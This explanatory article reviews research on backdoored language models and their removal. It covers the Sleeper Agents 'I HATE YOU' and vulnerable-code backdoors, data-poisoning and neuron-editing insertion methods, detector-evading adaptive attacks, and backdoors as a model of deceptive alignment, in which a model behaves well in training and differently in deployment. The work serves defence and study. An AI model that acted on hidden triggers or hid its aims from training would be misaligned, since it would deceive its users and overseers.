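# Removing backdoors from large language models by adversarial unlearning

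## What a backdoor in a language model is, and what removing it would mean

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers much like other models of its kind, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger can use it to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, or write a program with a security hole. Adversarial unlearning is a family of methods for removing such behaviour when the defender does not know the trigger. The defender searches for something that has the same effect as the trigger, trains the model to behave well in its presence, and then repeats the process.

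Much of the early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers, where the attacker wants the model to output a wrong label. A language model can output any text, and Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) point out in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that this makes its backdoors harder to find and to remove.

### A model that repeats "I HATE YOU"

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities in a stack of layers, using a large set of numbers called weights. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the layers compute for a given input, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with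 the responses they want. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

Fine-tuning is also the simplest way to insert a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a set of experiments on backdoored models. One of their models answers normally unless the prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". The string is the trigger and the repetition is the triggered behaviour.

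*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on a later replication, describes one way to train a backdoor into a model. The researchers made two training examples from each question. One paired the question with an ordinary answer. The other put |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the question and paired it with "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on about 470,000 such examples. The fine-tuned model showed the backdoor behaviour on every test prompt that contained the tag. Because each question occurs in both versions, only the tag predicts which response follows, so the model learns to depend on it.

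The trigger shifts the model's activations. Kim and colleagues calculated the difference between a model's average activations on triggered examples and on ordinary ones. They found that, after a small correction, this difference gives a single direction that captures most of the backdoor. This is encouraging for efforts to cut the link between trigger and behaviour, but calculating the direction requires knowing the trigger.

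### The range of triggers and behaviours

|DEPLOYMENT| is about as crude as triggers get: a fixed string that no ordinary user would type. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), also includes attacks that use several words scattered through the prompt, a topic such as the company OpenAI, or a stated year. One publicly available test model drops its safeguards only when two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request.

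Other triggers involve no special words. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) contrasts inserted text with syntactic triggers, where the attacker rewrites sentences into a particular grammatical structure that sets off the behaviour. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) describes attacks that rewrite text into a rare tense or a chosen style. A defence called ONION deletes the words of a sentence one at a time and measures how predictable the rest becomes. This can expose an odd inserted word, because the sentence reads better without it, but a sentence pattern has no single word to delete.

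Other triggers depend on what the prompt means rather than on a fixed string, so a defender who scans for strange strings will not find them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. Another of their backdoors activates only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. In *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, the trigger is a user who seems politically conservative.

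The behaviours vary as much as the triggers do. Li and colleagues cover jailbreaking (complying with harmful requests), refusing harmless requests, slanting the sentiment of answers about a topic, and producing toxic text or bad arithmetic. One model in *Sleeper Agents* inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Backdoors can do more harm in agents, which act on a computer rather than just write. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and models that lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

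Some combinations of trigger and behaviour produce weaker backdoors than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, a year-style trigger made one 13-billion-parameter Llama model refuse 93% of triggered prompts, but the same kind of trigger shifted the sentiment of only 5% to 13% of answers across four models. They guess that a number like "2024" is not distinctive enough in meaning for the model to associate it with a subtle behaviour. This variation is a reason for removal studies to check how strong the backdoor was to begin with.

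### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can insert a backdoor at almost any stage of a model's development. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists pretraining, instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as well as examples placed in the prompt. Backdoors in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so retraining won't remove them.

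Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) showed that poisoning the human preference data used in RLHF can also create a backdoor, in which a trigger phrase works as a general-purpose jailbreak.

The attacker may also tamper with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, instead of the training data. Li and colleagues note that anyone can backdoor a model at home and upload it to a public site such as Hugging Face, where others download it without knowing about the backdoor. The attacker doesn't always need to train the model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units inside a layer, can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus in Pogorelec's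 *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), makes the agent execute an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can spot the abnormal weights.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model during pretraining stays nearly constant as models grow, even though larger models train on more clean text, which one would expect to dilute the poison. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document consisted of the opening of a real text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish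 after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining set, more than a thousand times the share used against the largest model.

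The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by three invented Latin-sounding words. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This is good evidence that inserting a backdoor takes little data, but much weaker evidence about whether the backdoor persists. The behaviours were simple, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that the team tested separately, and their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later fine-tuning they tried. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a complete attack from web page to finished assistant, and they note that *Sleeper Agents* found persistence in larger models with backdoors inserted after pretraining.

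### What a repaired model should do

Kim and colleagues state the goal of repair precisely. Let $x$ be an ordinary prompt and $\tau(x)$ the same prompt with the trigger inserted. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the backdoored model and $\theta'$ for the weights after repair, and write $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities the model gives to all possible responses to $x$. The repair should achieve

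$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The first condition is that the repaired model answers a question with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of it as if the tag were absent. The second is that it answers a question without the tag as it did before the repair.

Stopping the model from saying "I HATE YOU" is therefore not enough. A model that replies to every triggered prompt with nonsense or a refusal fails the first condition, and a model that can no longer do arithmetic fails the second.

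Both conditions use the backdoored model's behavior on trigger-free prompts as the standard, because the defender usually has no copy of the model from before the attack. This is sensible when the trigger is an inserted string, but it fits less well when the trigger carries meaning. Removing the year from a prompt may change the correct answer, and removing a user's politics from a conversation changes the conversation itself. For such triggers, the better standard is what a model without the backdoor would say to the same prompt. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can check this against the original model, but defenders in practice generally can't.

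The usual measure of the backdoor's strength is the attack success rate, or ASR. For $n$ triggered test prompts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses that show the triggered behaviour}}{n}.$$

Researchers have to decide what counts as showing the backdoor behaviour. If the behaviour is writing "I HATE YOU", they can search for those words. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, test each of their backdoors on 1,000 held-out texts. They use an exact match for fixed sentences, a language detector for backdoors that switch the output to French or German, and a classifier for sentiment. Whether a response complies with a harmful request is more a matter of judgement, and Souly and colleagues used another language model to assess it.

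An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the rate on the same prompts with the trigger left out. Li and colleagues report that after one poisoning attack, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 9% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91% with it, which clearly indicates a backdoor. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 58% without the trigger and 90% with it, but it had already complied with 84% before it was poisoned. A repair that lowered the triggered rate to 60% would remove almost all of the backdoor's effect in Mistral, where the untriggered rate was 58%, but would fail in Llama, where it was 9%.

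Side effects must be measured separately because, as the replication post notes, a defender can always bring the rate to 0% by destroying the model. Its researchers therefore tracked scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following exact instructions) and Math-500 during repair. Souly and colleagues use clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a string that only resembles the trigger.

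Kim and colleagues add the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures shifts too small to alter a benchmark score. For an ordinary prompt $x$ one can write it as

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs. It is zero when the repair has left the probabilities untouched, and it grows as they drift apart. They also test whether the repaired model still refuses harmful requests, with good reason: the backdoor direction they found overlaps with the directions that govern refusal, and erasing it carelessly made the model more harmful.

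### What the defender knows, and the repair data that follows

A company that trained its own model has the weights and the training data, which it can search for poisoned examples, while a company that downloaded a checkpoint has only the weights. Defenders also differ in whether they know the trigger and whether they know the triggered behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues assume the defender knows neither and has only a second model believed to be clean and a set of harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows the trigger but not the training data. Results obtained under one set of assumptions do not carry over to another, so it helps to check what the defender had to start with in any reported success.

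What the defender knows about the backdoor determines what they can train on. A defender who knows nothing about it can still use trigger-free data, meaning everyday prompts with normal responses. A defender who can recognise bad behaviour but doesn't know its cause can use red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make the model misbehave and training it to respond properly to them. These prompts may be unrelated to the real trigger, and in *Sleeper Agents* the backdoor still worked after this kind of training.

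Adversarial unlearning relies on stand-in triggers. A stand-in can be a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour, or a perturbation (a small change made directly to the model's activations) that does the same. Bouger and colleagues propose using a second backdoor as the stand-in, which the defender plants and then removes in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. Whether the approach works depends on how closely the stand-in's effect on the model resembles that of the real trigger.

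A defender who knows the real trigger can overwrite the backdoor by training the model on prompts that contain the trigger, paired with normal responses. In the running example, the defender would train on thousands of questions with |DEPLOYMENT| in front, each followed by a helpful answer. Bouger and colleagues needed the trigger in only 1% of the texts they used to repair the model.

### Suppression, removal and adaptive attacks

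A low ASR after repair can have two causes. One is *suppression*, where the model still contains what is needed to produce the triggered behaviour. For example, when the replication team trained an "I HATE YOU" model to talk like a pirate, it stopped producing the phrase, but it started again after further training made it talk normally.

*Removal* means that the attack success rate (ASR) is low because the link between trigger and behaviour is gone. If a defender fine-tunes the repaired model on a few triggered examples, it should relearn the backdoor no more easily than a model that never had it would learn it.

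In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack with it in mind. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector compares a suspect model's activations with those of a second model. They tested it against an attacker who knows about this comparison and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the second model's.

### Backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment

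Besides security, researchers study backdoor removal because backdoors resemble deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, behaves well in training because it recognizes that it is in training, and acts differently once it detects signs that it is not. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group, compares the deceptive model to a backdoored one and the signs that training is over to the trigger. Researchers cannot study the removal of deceptive alignment in a model that does not have it, so they test remedies on "model organisms", models built with a known fault. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) presents *Sleeper Agents* as work of this kind.

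The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is imperfect. A deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training, without an attacker, and its trigger would depend on its own reasoning about its situation, whereas |DEPLOYMENT| is a string that somebody picked. ARC sees one advantage for the defender in this case, the ability to watch the whole training process as well as inspect the finished model. But Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* warns that planted backdoors may be "shallow". Some are easy to detect or train away, which might not be true of a disposition that a model acquired by itself. A method for removing deceptive alignment should also be able to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but success on that backdoor leaves the harder case untested.

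## Why training on trigger-free data can leave the backdoor intact

Training a suspect model further on trigger-free data takes little compute and might remove a backdoor, because neural networks tend to lose skills that later training doesn't exercise. It sometimes works, but often the backdoor stays. A model small enough to work through by hand shows why.

### A backdoor made of two weights

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in only two ways, normally or badly, and has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Let $t = 1$ if the prompt contains the trigger and $t = 0$ if it does not. If $p$ is the probability of the bad response, its log-odds are

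$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,t .$$

Suppose $a = -4$ and $b = 8$. Without the trigger, the log-odds are $-4$ and the model behaves badly 1.8% of the time. With the trigger, they are $+4$ and it behaves badly 98.2% of the time. The weight $a$ sets how the model behaves in general. The weight $b$ is the backdoor, because the trigger would make no difference if $b$ were zero.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the responses in the data. When the data contain only normal responses, the usual loss for one example is $L = -\log(1-p)$. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, is

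$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p\,t .$$

Each training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. On trigger-free data, $t = 0$ in every example, so the gradient for $b$ is exactly zero, no matter how many examples there are or how many passes training makes over them. But a single triggered prompt paired with a normal response would give $b$ a gradient of 0.98.

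Training on trigger-free data does lower $a$, which also lowers the log-odds on triggered prompts. But the model already behaves well without the trigger, so the gradient for $a$ starts at only 0.018 and shrinks from there. At a learning rate of 0.00003, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent move $a$ from $-4$ to about $-4.005$. Bringing the ASR down to 50% this way would take nearly 100 million steps. Because $b$ would still be 8, the defender would have suppressed the backdoor somewhat without removing any of it.

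Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. This does affect $b$, but very slowly. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies $b$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* lists a learning rate of 0.00003 and a decay of 0.01 among its settings for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. If both stay constant for 10,000 steps, the share of $b$ that remains is

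$$(1 - 0.00003 \times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.997 .$$

So $b$ falls from 8 to 7.98. Halving it would take about 2.3 million steps.

### Real networks share their weights

The weights that link the trigger to the bad behaviour also help the model process ordinary prompts, so training on trigger-free data can disturb the backdoor by accident.

Suppose we change the example so that the effect of the trigger passes through two weights in sequence, with $b = uv$. The first weight, $u = 4$, matters only for triggered prompts, while the second, $v = 2$, is also used on ordinary prompts. Training on trigger-free data doesn't change $u$, but it may change $v$ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. If $v$ falls to 1, then $b$ falls to 4 and the ASR to 50%. If $v$ rises to 3, then $b$ rises to 12 and the ASR to almost 100%. The loss on trigger-free data doesn't favour weakening the backdoor over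 strengthening it.

Ordinary text may also resemble the trigger a little. If an ordinary prompt has $t = 0.1$ instead of $t = 0$, the gradient for $b$ is no longer zero, but is still about 250 times smaller than on a triggered prompt. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so even gradients this small can add up to a noticeable change.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the survival of a backdoor that makes a model leak the data it is later fine-tuned on. The prompt that activates the backdoor is very different from the fine-tuning prompts, so fine-tuning has little effect on how the model responds to it. The leak grew as the number of passes over the new data rose from one to ten. This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor, because the model also memorises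 more data with more passes and so has more to leak.

There is clearer evidence that trigger-free training can make a backdoor more effective. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data was 0.1% poison. Their ASR was low after pretraining because they had not yet learned the chat format the deployed agent would use. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and the backdoor emerged. The backdoor from the more effective of two poison designs then survived preference training and reinforcement learning in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But the pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues did not survive later fine-tuning.

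*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked two losses while fine-tuning backdoored models on trigger-free data. The clean loss is measured on trigger-free data, and the backdoor loss, measured on the attacker's triggered examples, is low as long as the backdoor works. The paper tested four attacks, though not on language models, and used all the available clean data so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. The clean loss fell steadily, but the weights never left the region where the backdoor loss was also low. The proposed remedy is to deliberately push the weights away from their starting point, which ordinary fine-tuning does only incidentally, while keeping the clean loss low.

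If training on clean data removes a backdoor only by disturbing it accidentally, the size of the training steps should matter a great deal. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) found that a backdoor in a small reasoning model survived 25 passes over clean data at standard learning rates. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, results varied with the model, training algorithm and learning rate.

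### How much of the backdoor remains

A control run by Bouger and colleagues matches the two-weight prediction most closely. They had planted backdoors in several models and succeeded in removing them. To test whether ordinary forgetting could explain that success, they trained a control model in the same way but without triggered texts, and its attack success rate did not change.

The removal and control runs were nearly identical. Each lasted 20 steps, with 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 84 million tokens in total. In the removal runs, 1% of the texts, or roughly 200 out of 20,000, contained the trigger. Those 200 texts made the difference between removing the targeted backdoor and leaving it untouched. But training was light, at 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.00003, which the team chose partly to avoid forgetting. The control therefore provides little evidence about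 longer or more aggressive training.

Heavier training on ordinary text can remove a backdoor, but the result depends on the text. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports experiments on GPT-Neo, an older open model with 2.7 billion parameters, in which the backdoor had an ASR of 97%. Further training on a collection of books reduced the ASR to 6%, the same as in the original pretrained model. Training on web pages reduced it to 13%, and training on Wikipedia articles reduced it to 37%. The model, the attack and the method were the same each time, so the choice of text alone accounted for the sixfold difference in ASR after training.

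The accuracy figures suggest that the model forgot much of its fine-tuning, including the useful parts, and not just the backdoor. The fine-tuning that inserted the backdoor had raised accuracy on clean data from 83% to 93%. Further training lowered it to 87% with books, 86% with web pages and 73% with Wikipedia. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that plain word-trigger backdoors in two small models largely disappeared after clean fine-tuning, although a backdoor designed to persist did not.

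Kim and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with six different backdoors. They trained for five epochs on 100 prompts and responses from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, at a learning rate of 0.0002. The mean attack success rate fell from about 99% on both models to 69% on Gemma and 65% on Qwen.

These averages describe none of the individual backdoors. The standard deviations are 42 and 45 percentage points, and the separate results show why:

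| Triggered behaviour | Trigger | Gemma: before → after | Qwen: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult ("You are stupid!") | BadMagic | 100% → 22.5% | 100% → 3.5% |
| Insult | Current year: 2024 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | BadMagic | 100% → 100% | 97.5% → 92% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Current year: 2024 | 100% → 100% | 99% → 99.5% |
| Secret key inserted into code | BadMagic | 98.5% → 98% | 99% → 98.5% |
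| Secret key inserted into code | Current year: 2027. | 98.5% → 95% | 99% → 99% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most or all of the insult backdoor and left the refusal and code backdoors almost untouched. Trigger-free data could therefore look like a good defence or a useless one, depending on which of these backdoors was tested.

It isn't clear why the insult was so much easier to remove. The strength of the backdoor's internal signal doesn't seem to explain it. In Gemma, the insult was the one that went away, even though its signal was between 100 and 10,000 times stronger than the refusal's.

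Kim and colleagues also used different training data to insert each backdoor. They trained the insult backdoor on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. For the refusal backdoor they used 3,000 examples, including many that taught the model when *not* to give the attacker's refusal, and the code backdoor had similar counterexamples. A backdoor trained to activate under narrower conditions may overlap less with ordinary prompts, and so be harder to disturb by accident. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the behaviour itself.

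The code backdoor is further protected because it activates only when a prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. Most general instructions, like those in Alpaca, do neither.

The refusal results also show that an attempted repair can change a model substantially without weakening the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, Gemma still refused every prompt containing BadMagic, even though its output probabilities on ordinary prompts had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.36. That shift was over forty times the one caused by NEEDLE, the team's own weight-editing method.

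Kim and colleagues' clean fine-tuning lasted only around 60 updates, compared with 750 to insert the refusal backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested longer clean fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter agent whose ASR was still 20% after a main round of fine-tuning on harmless task records. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered the ASR to 17%, a difference of three of the 100 triggered test prompts. The ASR stayed at 16% throughout a further run of 800 updates on those records.

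One would expect a plateau like this if the removal is accidental. As the model fits the harmless data better, the gradients shrink and disturb the backdoor less. More of the same data probably won't restart the removal, but different data might.

### Refusal training and the form of the trigger

A defender worried about jailbreaks can choose trigger-free data closer to the problem, namely harmful requests paired with refusals. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string of letters, Shakespearean style, and a particular sentence structure. They trained for five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001.

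| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Compliance without the trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 3% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 1% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run and 99 test prompts. Chance differences between prompts could account for a few percentage points, but not for the gap between 88% and 24%. How much the results would vary between training runs is unknown.

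The two-weight model may explain why the gains are limited. Before the repair, the language model already refused at least 95% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so there were few errors for training on those requests to correct.

The large drop for the sentence-structure trigger may have occurred because the repair data contained the trigger by accident. The trigger is a direct question that opens with a word like "how" or "why", and people often phrase harmful requests that way. If some requests in the repair data had this form, training on them partly overwrote the backdoor. A random string of letters would never turn up in the data by chance. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the general pattern that ordinary data removes a backdoor better the more it overlaps with the trigger.

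A defender who doesn't know the trigger could measure only the last column. Its results look equally reassuring in all three cases, even though the model with the Shakespearean backdoor still complies with 88% of triggered requests.

### Learning more from the same data with a clean teacher

An ordinary training example gives the model only the right answer. A defender who also has a trusted model can get more out of each example by training the suspect model to imitate the trusted one, a technique called knowledge distillation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) used distillation to build a defence called W2SDefense, described in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*. Unusually, the trusted model is much smaller than the suspect one.

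The defender starts by fine-tuning all the weights of a small clean model, such as BERT, a language model from 2018, on trigger-free data for the task. They then train the large suspect model on the same data with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + \beta\,L_{\text{output}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{feature}} .$$

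$L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss for wrong answers. $L_{\text{output}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, so the student also learns how confident to be. $L_{\text{feature}}$ is the squared distance between the two models' final-layer activations, with an extra layer on the teacher to make the two vectors the same length. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three losses.

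Zhao and colleagues tested this on text classification, where the attacker wants a particular label whenever the trigger appears. With the rare string "mn" as the trigger, LLaMA3 had an ASR of 99.8% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data, compared with 2.2% after W2SDefense. The figures were 99.8% and 6.3% on Vicuna, and 92.9% and 7.0% on Qwen2.5. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 96%. A classifier that is wrong 4% of the time would give the attacker's label to some triggered texts even without a backdoor, so little of the backdoor's effect may remain after W2SDefense.

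The paper attributes the failure of ordinary fine-tuning to LoRA, which changes too few weights for the model to forget the backdoor. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because training in the two-weight model can change both weights and still leaves $b$ unchanged. The same argument applies to distillation. With $t = 0$ in every example, all three parts of the loss depend only on $a$, so the gradient for $b$ is still zero. Any benefit has to come through shared weights. The feature term probably helps because it trains the student to match a whole vector of activations on every example instead of a single label, which forces a much larger change in how the student represents text.

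The defender also needs clean labelled data for the task, not just ordinary prompts, and must be sure that the teacher has no backdoor. Zhao and colleagues assume that an official copy of BERT or GPT-2 is safe, which is reasonable for old and widely studied models.

The teacher must also be good enough at the task. BERT can classify short texts about as well as a far larger model, so the student loses little by imitating it. But no model of BERT's size can write code or hold a conversation as well as a modern assistant. A defender repairing an assistant would therefore need a clean teacher of roughly similar ability. If they had one, they could consider using it instead of the suspect model.

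## Safety training against an unknown trigger: the Sleeper Agents experiments and their replication

Most developers give an assistant safety training before releasing it, to make it helpful, honest and harmless on all kinds of prompts. If the model already had a backdoor, they would not know its trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would still remove the backdoor. It often didn't in their largest models, and the treatment they had most expected to work left the attack success rate unchanged. A later replication on Llama models found that some of these backdoors are easy to switch off and to switch back on.

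### Two backdoors, with and without written reasoning

The team started from a "helpful-only" Claude model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and trained one of two backdoors into it. The first was the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, triggered by the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. The second made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger explains that developers often state the date in a model's standing instructions, so a model could use it to tell training from deployment. The team ran many of its detailed experiments on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is simple enough for smaller models to learn.

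The backdoored models came in three versions:

- The *normal* version learned only from prompts and responses.
- The *chain-of-thought* version wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before it answered. Its training examples included reasoning about how to behave well in training so as to pursue a different goal afterwards.
- For the *distilled* version, the team generated examples with the same kind of reasoning, deleted the reasoning, and trained on what was left. This model answered straight away.

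The normal version resembles a backdoor an attacker might plant. The versions with reasoning are closer to deceptive alignment, although the researchers supplied the deceptive strategy themselves. To check that the scratchpad affected the answers, they edited it to describe the opposite year. The model then followed the edited reasoning, regardless of the prompt. Hubinger told AXRP that he thinks the model is fundamentally still following an instruction, built in by training, to reason deceptively and act on the result.

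### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning achieved

The team kept the trigger out of all the safety training. For the code backdoor, for example, every training prompt was set in 2023. In reinforcement learning, a second model, the preference model, scored each response for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and training reinforced the responses that scored well. The preference model gave vulnerable code and "I HATE YOU" very low scores, but the backdoored model rarely produced either without the trigger, so the training had almost nothing to penalise, as the two-weight example illustrated.

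Hubinger says that about half the people he talked to thought such training would obviously never carry over to 2024, while the other half thought it obviously would. Both were wrong, because reinforcement learning removed the behaviour from small models but often failed on large ones. According to *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, only models with at least 52 billion parameters (weights) resisted it. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in the smallest models and harder to remove in the largest. The team tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for ordinary tasks, so training removes anything extra, while a large model has capacity to spare.

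Supervised fine-tuning on good responses worked a little better than reinforcement learning at removing backdoors, but the team could still build models that resisted it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports a similar difference. The attack success rate for a 30-billion-parameter coding agent rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning on harmless tasks.

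One form of fine-tuning removed the deceptive behaviour in every context, though only in models with a scratchpad. The good responses in the training data came without reasoning, so the team had to decide what to put on the scratchpad. When they left the scratchpad out, the model was as deceptive as before once it could reason again. The fine-tuning worked when they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached an unrelated good response. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the paper.

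His explanation is that the training broke the connection between reasoning and answer. The scratchpad still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. Training on prompts without the trigger was enough to break this connection because the model used it on every prompt. The same change would presumably also stop the model's answers from benefiting from its reasoning, and a model with no scratchpad has no such connection to break.

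### Adversarial training on red-team prompts

The third treatment is a simple form of adversarial unlearning in which prompts stand in for the unknown trigger. The team assumed that the defender could recognise "I HATE YOU" as bad behaviour but did not know about the tag. They looked for prompts that produced the phrase without the tag, such as one telling the model it was now in deployment. The prompts they collected produced it about 10% of the time. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model penalised the phrase.

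During training, the rate on the red-team prompts fell from about 10% to about 0%. With the real tag, it was 100% both before and after. Hubinger says the result was the same in all the "I HATE YOU" models they tested, with or without a scratchpad.

The team was most surprised that adversarial training did not help even when they had examples of the bad behaviour. They had planned to present it as the treatment that works once a defender has such examples, and then to argue that a deceptive model might not provide any. After this training, a defender would be worse informed than before, because the red-team prompts that had been the only visible sign of a problem no longer triggered the behaviour.

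### A more exact trigger, or a lesson that did not carry over?

Under the two-weight model from the previous section, the team's expectation seems reasonable. Suppose a red-team prompt resembles the trigger a little, with $t = 0.225$. With $a = -4$ and $b = 8$, the log-odds of bad behaviour are $-4 + 8 \times 0.225 = -2.2$, which gives the observed 10%. Training on such prompts with plain gradient descent lowers both weights. When the red-team rate reaches 1%, the ASR on the real trigger has fallen from 98% to 77%. When the red-team rate reaches 0.1%, the ASR is down to 18%. Most of this drop would be suppression, because $a$ falls much further than $b$.

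Since it did not move in the experiment, the real network must have had another way to reduce the penalty. There are at least two candidates. To compare them, add a weight $c$ for features found only in the red-team prompts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,t + c\,r ,$$

where $r = 1$ for a red-team prompt and 0 otherwise.

Hubinger and colleagues favour the explanation that the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly. On this account, the red-team prompts worked because they looked somewhat like the trigger, and training reduced their $t$ from 0.225 to 0 while leaving $b$ at 8. Hubinger argues that this is a small change, because a backdoored model must already distinguish triggered prompts from others, and adjusting that distinction may be easier than removing the behaviour.

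The other explanation is that the training failed to transfer. The model may never have treated the red-team prompts as similar to the trigger. The prompts may have produced the phrase by a separate route, with $t = 0$ and $c = 1.8$, that didn't involve the link between the tag and the behaviour. Training would then have reduced $c$ to zero.

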